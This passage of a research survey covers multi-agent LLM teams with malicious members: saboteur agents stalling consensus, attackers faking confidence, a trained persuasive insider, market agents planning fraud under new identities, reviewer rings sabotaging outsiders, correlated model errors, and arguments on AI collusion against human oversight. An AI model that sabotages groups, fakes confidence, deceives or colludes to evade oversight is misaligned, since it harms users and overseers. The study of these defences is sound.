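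Narang and colleagues measured how a shared flaw affects a rule that accepts whatever three of four models support. When one model had learned bad medical advice, the group gave bad advice in 1 of 80 replies. The number rose to 13 with two such models and 36 with three. They also warn that one supplier could provide several data sets under different names and so create the agreement that the method relies on.

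## Experiments on teams of language-model agents with a malicious member

Proofs about fault-tolerant protocols assume that every honest member follows the rules exactly, but language models follow instructions only roughly, and a malicious member can try to persuade them to break the rules. Since 2025, several research groups have given teams of language models a joint task, added members that try to sabotage it, and measured how often the others still succeed.

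### Agreeing on a number

In the simplest of these tasks, the agents only have to pick the same number. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50, and no agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sent the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeded only if all the honest agents ended up with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

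Without any malicious agents, 42% of runs succeeded. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded in 16% of runs, and the larger Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67%. Groups of four agents succeeded in 47% of runs, compared with 33% for groups of 16. Just mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75% to 59%.

Berdoz and his co-authors then put one to four malicious agents in a group with eight honest copies of the larger model. The prompt told the malicious agents to appear cooperative while keeping the honest ones from all holding the same number. Unlike the treacherous commander, they had to send the same message to everyone. Agreement collapsed even with one malicious agent. The honest agents rarely settled on a bad number, and in most failed runs they ran out of time.

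The rules of the game made stalling easy. The malicious agents are told that voting to continue is usually best. If four of 12 agents do so, the game ends only when all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round. The honest agents' instructions are also inconsistent. One line requires all agents to propose the same number to win, while another requires only the honest agents to do so. An honest agent that took the first line literally would keep waiting for the malicious agents to agree.

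### Discarding extreme values

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. They told some malicious agents to push the honest agents' numbers up and others to push them down. The agents did not vote on stopping. A run lasted a fixed number of rounds and succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number at the end, whatever it was. Under the one-third limit, a suitable protocol could tolerate seven malicious agents alongside the 15 honest ones. The models often failed to agree with two malicious agents, and never agreed in 30 runs with six.

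Anand and Pappas then added a filter that engineers developed in the 1980s for faulty computers. Before each round, a program does the following for each honest agent:

1. It collects the numbers that all the agents proposed in the previous round and sorts them.
2. It deletes the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest, where $f$ is the number of malicious agents the designer expects.
3. It shows the model only the numbers that are left, and the model proposes a new one.

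Suppose five honest agents propose 18, 20, 24, 25 and 31, two malicious ones propose 2 and 48, and $f=2$. The filter deletes 2, 18, 31 and 48, so the model receives 20, 24 and 25. As with a trimmed average, the remaining numbers lie within the range of the honest proposals. In the original algorithm, each computer then calculates its next number with a fixed formula, which the proof of agreement depends on. Here the model chooses the next number, so the guarantee covers the numbers it receives but not the one it proposes.

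With the filter, the honest agents agreed in nearly every run, even when there were more malicious agents than the one-third limit allows. This is consistent with the theory, because exceeding the limit means only that some attack can succeed, and Anand and Pappas had told their attackers to push towards the extremes, which the filter deletes. They point out that an attacker who stayed within the range of the honest agents' values might get past the filter. In a second network, where some agents could not receive each other's messages, the honest agents mostly agreed without the filter as long as the network met the theory's conditions, and adding the filter helped little.

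The filter also raised agreement from 60% to 100% in sets of ten runs with no malicious agents and $f=6$. Part of its benefit therefore probably comes from leaving a small model with fewer numbers to choose from. The exact rates are unreliable because the samples are small. With two malicious agents, no filter and the usual settings, success rates ranged from 10% to 70% across different sets of ten runs.

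The task is easy for a conventional program. All the agents receive the same list of numbers, so if each honest agent proposed the median, they would agree after one round and keep agreeing. The models fail because they don't settle on a common rule. But people who set up teams of language models usually want a plan or a written answer rather than a number, so a filter needs some other way to order the replies.

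### Trusting the most confident agent

A group can rank its agents' written answers by confidence. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) let each agent adopt a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then returns the answer whose supporters are most confident on average. Each agent either states its confidence or is scored by a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is right.

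Zheng and colleagues report good results with six malicious agents out of seven, far beyond the one-third limit. However, none of the six was trying to do harm. In the tests with stated confidence, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the "malicious" ones were GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model given an ordinary request to solve the problem. The probe tests paired Llama 3.1 with Llama 3 in the same way. They picked each task's ten questions because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong.

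Even so, the weaker model was often right. In a preliminary maths test, the seven agents' first answers were right 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the network. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six "malicious" agents must have been right at least 57% of the time.

The table shows the results for several networks. The safety questions come from XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

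| Network | Probe: agents right at the end | Probe: group answer right | Stated confidence: group right, maths | Stated confidence: group right, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| Star, honest agent at the centre | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Random links | 57% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Chain | 43% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Star, malicious agent at the centre | 29% | 100% | 90% | 20% |

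The shape of the network explains the first column. In the probe tests, only the honest agent began with the right answer, and it convinced only its direct neighbours. When it sat at the edge of a star, it had one neighbour, so two of the seven agents (29%) ended up right. The group's answer was still right every time because the most confident agent alone decides it.

The method's weakness is that a malicious agent that seems more confident than the honest ones would decide the answer. Stated confidence is easy to fake. Using a probe to measure confidence is harder to fool, but it requires access to the internal activity of every agent, including those that other people run.

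### Scoring other agents' answers

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tried the stated-confidence method against attackers that always claim to be completely certain. They compared it with a method of their own, in which each agent judges the others' answers for itself:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
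2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores every answer it receives by solving the problem independently and comparing, and it ignores whatever confidence the sender claims.
4. It discards the $F$ lowest-scoring answers, but only if they score below its own.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for six rounds.

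The network needs enough links to stay connected after these deletions. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with $F+1$ or more neighbours outside that group. Deleting $F$ messages per agent then cannot split the network into groups that no longer receive each other's messages. A network of seven agents can meet this condition for $F=3$ if every agent is linked to every other, but it can also do so with fewer links.

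Most of the tests used four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one attacker. The attacker sent answers that a weak model had given to a different question. The table shows how often the strong agents answered correctly before and after the discussion, on 100 maths problems and 30 common-sense questions.

| Network | Maths, stated confidence | Maths, own scoring | Common sense, stated confidence | Common sense, own scoring |
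|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest links | 79% → 48% | 77% → 80% | 83% → 39% | 83% → 78% |
| Everyone linked | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Random links | 80% → 41% | 80% → 77% | 83% → 23% | 84% → 78% |

When agents stated their own confidence scores, the shape of the network made little difference, and one attacker ruined the result on every network.

The strong agents in the table gained almost nothing from the discussion, even when they did their own scoring. In another test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol faced three attackers on problems from a mathematics competition. All four copies had solved every problem before the discussion. Afterwards, they were right 93% of the time when they did their own scoring and 10% of the time when they used stated confidence. A majority vote on the seven agents' first answers, without any discussion, would have been right every time.

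Discussion helped more when the honest agents were less able. On a set of 500 maths problems with small open models, accuracy rose from about 43% to between 55% and 60% for the weak agents, and from 68% to about 71% for the strong ones. Discussion took 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for asking every agent once.

These attackers were not a hard test, because a competent model can easily reject an answer to a different question. The filter keeps any answer that scores well, which may include a wrong answer with a convincing argument. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent can give correct answers low scores and discard them.

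### An insider trained to persuade

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a much better attacker by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to mislead a group of three larger Qwen3.5-9B agents. They tested it against all three kinds of filter. In their number game, agents choose positions from 0 to 20 and have ten rounds to agree on one. The table shows how often the three honest agents agreed. A dash means the filter doesn't apply.

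| Fourth agent | No filter | Extremes deleted | Stated confidence | Own scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not attacking | 46% | – | 72% | 25% |
| Sends random numbers | 30% | 66% | – | 30% |
| Always sends an extreme number | 24% | 37% | – | 30% |
| Prompted to prevent agreement | 32% | 47% | 41% | 29% |
| Trained to prevent agreement | 14% | 23% | 14% | 14% |

The prompted attacker did no more damage than one that sent random numbers. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier results of Berdoz's group and of Anand and Pappas, who used only prompted attackers. Deleting extreme values was enough to offset the damage from the prompted attacker but not from the trained one.

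In a second task, the agents debated multiple-choice exam questions for three rounds while the insider argued for a wrong option. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%. An untrained copy of the insider's model lowered it only to 61%. With the three filters, in the order of the table, accuracy under attack was 46%, 32% and 37%. Another model that read the transcripts correctly named the insider in 13% of debates. It also named an agent as the insider in 21% of debates that had none.

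In the number game, the insider had no effect when the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B or when it could talk to only one member of the group.

Training the honest agents worked better than filtering their messages. Ju and colleagues collected debates in which the insider was present and trained the agents to prefer the answer they would have given without it. Accuracy under attack rose to 69%. It was 68% against a persuader built by other researchers, so the agents had not just learned to resist one opponent. Their accuracy in ordinary debates was 71%, no worse than before the training. But nobody retrained the insider against the trained agents, and it might have found new arguments that worked.

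### Why the results seem to conflict

Six malicious agents in a group of seven did little harm in one study, while one in a group of nine prevented agreement in another. The best-supported explanation is the large difference between the attackers. The six were weaker models performing the task as well as they could. When Lee's group also let attackers claim false confidence, the same method failed on every network. Ju's comparison of prompted and trained insiders also supports this explanation, because only the attacker's skill changed while the group and the task stayed the same.

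The studies also count success differently. Zheng and colleagues count a run as a success if the group's final answer is right, even when five of the seven agents still hold a wrong one. Berdoz and colleagues count a run as a success only if every honest agent holds the same number.

*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, with no attackers. Each agent knew one fact about a company's workload, and the group had to work out how many staff the company needed. In the harder version, some facts repeated or cancelled others. When the agents explained their reasoning to one another in this version, the group's median estimate was right in 68% of runs, but only 38% of runs had both a correct median and estimates that were all close together. Nobody had told the agents to agree, so the lower figure doesn't mean that they couldn't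 have.

Whether the agents can check an answer probably also matters. An agent can work through a maths problem and reject a wrong solution, but no calculation shows that the group should agree on 23 rather than 31. Ju's results for untrained attackers are consistent with this. The prompted attacker cut agreement on a number by nearly a third, while the untrained debater cut accuracy on exam questions by about a ninth, though comparing agreement with accuracy is rough. However, being able to check answers gave little protection against the trained insider.

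Many of the failures that happened without any attacker occurred because the models were small. Berdoz's larger model did four times as well as the smaller one. In the easier version of Gao's task, the smallest Claude model succeeded in 21 of 40 runs, while the other five models succeeded in 39 or 40. Size doesn't explain every failure, because in the harder version Claude Sonnet succeeded in all 40 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in only five. Capable models can also fail when they have to follow a bad rule. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 100% to 10% on the competition problems because the method required it to copy whichever agent claimed to be most confident.

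### Malice on instruction

An agent prompted to misbehave differs from one with a harmful aim of its own. The prompted agent attacks from the first round because that is its whole task. An agent with its own aim would choose its own target, could cooperate for months and attack only when the stakes were high, and might behave well whenever it suspected a test. The trained insider is a closer model of such an agent because it became skilled at doing damage, but the researchers set its goal and it attacked in every debate.

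These experiments can measure how much a particular kind of sabotage hurts a group, because the harm doesn't depend on the saboteur's reasons. They cannot show how often a model would sabotage its group without being told to, or how hard it would try.

In some simulated markets, models can cheat but are not told to. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), reputation is the only thing that deters sellers from cheating. Every seller planned to cheat buyers near the end, when a bad reputation would no longer hurt them, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. These figures describe plans, not completed frauds. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market, and in one of its settings all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer.

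Opponents seeking profit can also find ways to manipulate a model. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) describes first-price auctions in which one bidder suggests that both sides keep their bids around 15, then bids 20. Another bidder posts a fake notice from the organisers saying that its rival is a "control participant" and must bid 0 or 1. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides a simulated market of restaurants and customers for testing similar tricks, such as fake credentials and instructions hidden in messages.

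All of these agents want to gain something, so fines or deposits could in principle deter them. However, *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) finds that rings of reviewers sabotage outsiders more than the incentive to maximise the ring's acceptances explains. In the experiment, 50 agents submit papers and review one another's over ten rounds, and two rings of five can favour their own members. Under two different acceptance rules, ring members running on a DeepSeek model sabotaged outsiders' papers in 75% and 80% of the cases where they could, compared with 12% and 20% for reviewers outside the rings.

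### Whether language models bid spitefully

In a second-price auction, spite should lead bidders to bid above their values. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran such auctions with three copies of the same model bidding against each other. In the human experiment they used for comparison, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below. Most of the models erred by bidding too low. About four fifths of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were below value. GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly its value in all but one of 87 bids. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku erred mostly by bidding too high, which it did in about two thirds of its inaccurate bids.

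This is some indirect evidence against spite as a default. Every bidder was instructed to maximise its own expected profit, so a model that followed the instructions would not have acted on any spite it had. Claude's high bids could equally be mistakes.

Other games give models a more direct opportunity to hurt someone. In Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues' *neuralFOMO* (2025), a model chooses how many points it and another model receive. One set of options was:

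| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Best choice for a spite weight of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

The last column applies the earlier spite weight $\alpha$, the number of points a player would give up to make the other player lose one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, often with an ethical justification, although B loses the chooser one point and the other model six. Llama 4 Maverick moved on to options that did the other model serious damage and also lost Llama points. The choices are better evidence than the study's three scores, because the score meant to measure self-interest rises when a model takes fewer points than it could.

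The choices do not prove spite either. The prompt presented the game as a competitive evaluation and told the model whether it was ahead or behind. A model that inferred from this that the higher score wins would give the other player's points a weight of 1 without ill will, like the bidding programs in the Trading Agent Competition.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that small models tended to punish the players who contributed most to a shared pot. In the game, four players decide how much to contribute, and each can then pay to punish another. Revenge cannot explain the pattern, because it appeared in the first round, and neither can calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction". For each extra token a player contributed, the punishment it received rose by 0.62 with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and by 0.41 with one of 14 billion. People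 sometimes punish generous players too, but because the tendency was weaker in the larger model, it may just be confusion about what the punishment is for.

The Zurich auction experiment distinguished spite from error by replacing the human rival with a computer with no stake in the outcome. None of these studies makes the same comparison for language models. A study could do so by telling a bidder in some auctions that its rival's profit goes to nobody.

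## When the assumed number of malicious members is wrong

The guarantees for choice rules, agreement protocols, trimmed averages and consensus sampling all depend on how many members may be malicious, which the designer has to guess. The guess can be too low if one attacker has joined under several names, members that look separate share a flaw, or self-interested members help the malicious ones.

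### One bidder under two names

In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins a system under many names to get past a limit based on the number of names. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) connects this with false-name bidding, in which one bidder enters an auction as several people.

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which false-name bids are profitable under VCG. Two items are for sale. Ann values each at 7 and the pair at 14. Bob wants only the pair, which he values at 12.

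| How Ann bids | What she pays | Her gain |
|---|---|---|
| 14 for the pair, under one name | 12 | 2 |
| 7 for each item, under two names | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 |

VCG charges each name for the loss it causes everyone else, and it counts Ann's second name as someone else. Without her first name, Bob would take the pair and the others would get a total of 12. With it, the others get a total of 7, all of which goes to her second name, so the first name pays the difference of 5.

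Ann should have won anyway, so only the seller loses. In one of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples, the wrong bidder wins. She values a pair of items at 80, her rival values it at 100, and neither has any use for a single item. She bids 80 on each item, using a different name for each, and wins both for 20 each. If she bid 100 on each, she would pay nothing, like the department that registered twice in the server example.

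Changing the payment rule cannot solve the problem. Yokoo and colleagues prove that when bidders can use several names, no auction for several items can always choose the best allocation and make honest bidding under one name a dominant strategy. The proof works with the numbers in the table. Suppose two different people each want one item at 7, and Bob still offers 12 for the pair. The two people win, and the auction can't charge either of them more than about 5, because a bid just above 5 would have won too. Ann could get the pair for about 10 by pretending to be both of them, so the auction can't charge her more than that when she bids under one name. But then someone who values the items at 5.50 each, 11 together, can win by claiming to value them at 7 each, and pay at most about 10, even though Bob values the pair more.

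VCG is safe from false names if an item never adds more value for a bidder who already has more items, as with identical units that are each worth no more than the one before. But this condition must hold for the values bidders report as well as their true values. If Bob wants neither of two items but claims to want only the pair, Ann gains by splitting her bid between two names. Yokoo and colleagues mention this possibility and note that such a report would be irrational for Bob, but a malicious Bob might make it anyway.

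### Identity checks and entry costs

Requiring official identification would stop most false names, but Conitzer and Yokoo expect that it would also ruin most online services, because users don't want to hand it over. Weaker checks only limit the number of names. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, stops a program from registering thousands of accounts, but a person can still register three. It also can't tell one AI agent from another. A limit on accounts per internet address has to be high because many people may share an address. Social networks can help, since an attacker can easily link false accounts to each other but has trouble getting genuine users to link to them. None of these weaker checks is enough for an auction in which a bidder can profit by using just two names.

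In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes checking only whether certain groups of reports came from different people, and discarding some of those reports if they did not. In Ann's auction, the seller would need to compare only the two winners. The aim is to check just enough to make false names unprofitable. A malicious bidder might therefore still use them in a way that earns nothing, because the seller would not check for it.

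*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) shows that entry costs can also restore honest behaviour in a choice between two options. If extra votes are free, the best rule that gives nobody a reason to vote twice is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise flip a coin, so one dissenter among 101 voters forces a coin flip.

Now suppose each extra vote costs $c$, and getting the preferred option is worth 1 to a voter. If both options have at least one vote, the best rule picks the leading option with probability

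$$\min\left(1,\ \tfrac12+c\times\text{lead}\right).$$

If an extra vote costs $c=0.15$, an option with a two-vote lead wins 80% of the time. Each extra vote raises an option's chance of winning by at most 0.15, so nobody gains by buying one. In large groups, the lead is usually big enough that the majority's option is almost certain to win.

Voters who share the cost can still defeat this rule. If the vote is tied at two each, two allies can each buy one more vote for 0.15. This raises their option's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and each ally gains 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer find the best rule that withstands such alliances, but it responds much less to votes. If $c=0.1$ and each voter is between one third and two thirds likely to prefer a given option, the rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large groups.

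### Different models with the same flaw

Suppose a user consults five AI models, each with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and follows the majority. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least three models are flawed is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom5i\,0.1^i\,0.9^{5-i}\approx 0.9\%.$$

If the five members are copies of one model, they are either all flawed or all sound, and the chance that all five are flawed is 10%. Different models fall somewhere between this case and independent failure, and several research groups have measured how often they make the same mistakes.

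*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others' errors about 5 points more often. More accurate models therefore tend to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies build them.

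*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

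$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39}\approx 2.2 .$$

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the answers counted as errors are matters of judgement.

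The next table applies a correlation of 0.39 to the five models in the example.

| How the flaws are related | Chance of a flawed majority |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9% |
| Like copies 39% of the time, otherwise independent | 4.4% |
| Some tasks are harder for every model, with a correlation of 0.39 | 7.4% |
| Always like copies | 10% |

The two middle rows have the same correlation but different risks. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and no two have correlated errors. If the third is wrong exactly when only one of the other two is wrong, the three never all fail together. If it is wrong exactly when the other two are both wrong or both right, all three fail together a quarter of the time.

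Chen therefore measured how often all the models failed together. In his test of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, every model failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. No vote among the 67 could have been right on those 17 problems. However, the models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer, and 17 is a small number. Some test questions may also be faulty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests this as one reason that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes share confident errors.

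Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the answer is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

The study used probes to read the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, shared errors rose slightly. Accuracy matters as much as diversity. By the formula, if each model accepts 20% of false claims, the same drop in correlation would cut shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates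 to 17% while the correlation stays at 0.36 would cut them to 8.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no answer key. The tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The test can show that a designer has assumed too few shared flaws, but it cannot show that she has assumed enough, because it misses models that consistently give the wrong answer.

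All these studies measured ordinary mistakes. A backdoor planted at one company has no obvious way into another company's model, so models from different developers may be close to independent for that threat. But a flaw that comes from text that every developer trains on could spread as the mistakes do.

### Malicious members that work together

Guarantees against malicious members usually hold even if those members coordinate. For example, Kalai and colleagues let a single attacker control every model outside the safe group. Many guarantees are weaker for self-interested members because they assume each one decides alone.

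| Design | Can malicious members coordinate? | Can self-interested members coordinate? |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Yes, honesty stays best for everyone else | No |
| Median of single numbers | Yes, if they are a minority | Yes |
| Eliaz's choice rules | Yes, up to $k$ | No |
| BAR-B backup service | Yes, up to $f$ | Only if the designer counts them as malicious |
| $(k,t)$-robust protocols | Yes, up to $t$ | Yes, up to $k$ |
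| Consensus sampling | Yes, up to $k-s$ | Does not apply |

"Yes" means the design's guarantee still holds, though the outcome may be affected. The $(k,t)$-robust protocols cover the most cases, since *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* also allows for malicious members helping the self-interested group.

A mechanism can resist coalitions without resisting false names, or the reverse. No group of voters can move the median vote so that every member of the group gains, but one person can move it anywhere by voting enough times under false names. A VCG auction can have the opposite weakness. Suppose it sells two identical items to two bidders who each value a first item at 10 and a second at 9. Neither bidder gains by using false names, but the two can gain by colluding. If both bid honestly, each wins one item and pays 9. If both claim to want only one item, each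 still wins one but pays nothing.

### Can a designer prevent collusion between AI systems?

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that a designer can get reliable answers from very capable AI systems without trusting any of them, by arranging them so that collusion is unlikely to succeed. Collusion is hardest when there are many different systems, communication is limited, decisions are one-off, and a single defector can spoil the plan.

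Drexler thinks that a sensible division of work already creates most of these conditions. Some systems propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry out small parts of it, and separate systems monitor the results. A deceptive plan succeeds only if every critic that notices the deception fails to report it. If 20 critics each have an independent 20% chance of reporting it, there is about a 1% chance that none of them will. If the critics are copies that always act alike, that chance rises to 80%.

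The most common objection is that systems much more capable than their designers would find a way to cooperate if they all benefited. Two systems with different goals may both prefer sharing control to leaving it with people, and only directly opposed goals would rule out every such bargain. The systems might also predict each other's behaviour much better than people could, which would make people less dependable partners than other systems.

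Defenders of Drexler's view reply that systems with different goals have no special reason to side with each other against people. Any that partly share human aims might side with people instead. This depends on how many such systems there are and how much power they have, which neither side can yet measure.

Other critics doubt that real systems would meet the conditions. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and limits on communication are hard to enforce among agents that trade over the internet. The measurements of shared errors support the first doubt, though models can make the same mistakes without having the same goals. Drexler proposes counting copies of a model as a single source of information.

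Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails does not refute him. But a designer needs to know whether her own arrangement works, and she can't learn that from his argument. The argument is more persuasive for large, varied groups with separate tasks than for two powerful models that check each other, because two models have no third party to break an agreement between them.

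### What to do without a credible limit

A designer who cannot justify any particular limit on the number of malicious models can require every model to agree, as consensus sampling does with $s=1$, but one malicious model can then block every answer. This suits a request for new software, which can wait, better than an emergency decision, where delay may be the harm the attacker wants. Requiring agreement also does not remove the risk from shared flaws. With the five models in the earlier example, the chance that all are flawed is one in 100,000 if the flaws are independent, but 10% if the models are copies.

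Restricting what a group of agents can decide limits the harm even if every member is malicious. If the group can only choose among three suppliers that its owner has already approved, the most harm it can do is to pick the worst of the three instead of the best. A designer can also give the group tasks whose results a simple, trusted program can check, such as finding a timetable with no clashes. Malicious agents can then fail to produce a timetable, but they can't get a faulty one accepted.

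If the designer can neither postpone nor restrict a decision, she can choose a rule whose damage grows gradually. Suppose 101 members rate something from 0 to 10. The honest ones all say 4 and the malicious ones all say 10.

| Malicious members | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 51 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

The median is better than the average while honest members are a majority, but much worse once they are not. The average changes slowly as the number of malicious members grows because the scale limits each report, but averaging also gives self-interested members a reason to exaggerate.

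Under Wagman and Conitzer's voting rule, each option's chance of winning also changes gradually as false votes are added. Suppose option A has 60 votes and B has 45, and an attacker adds 20 false votes for B. Under majority rule, A's chance of winning falls from 100% to zero. Under their rule with $c=0.01$, it falls from 65% to 45%. The drawback is that B wins 35% of the time even when nobody cheats.
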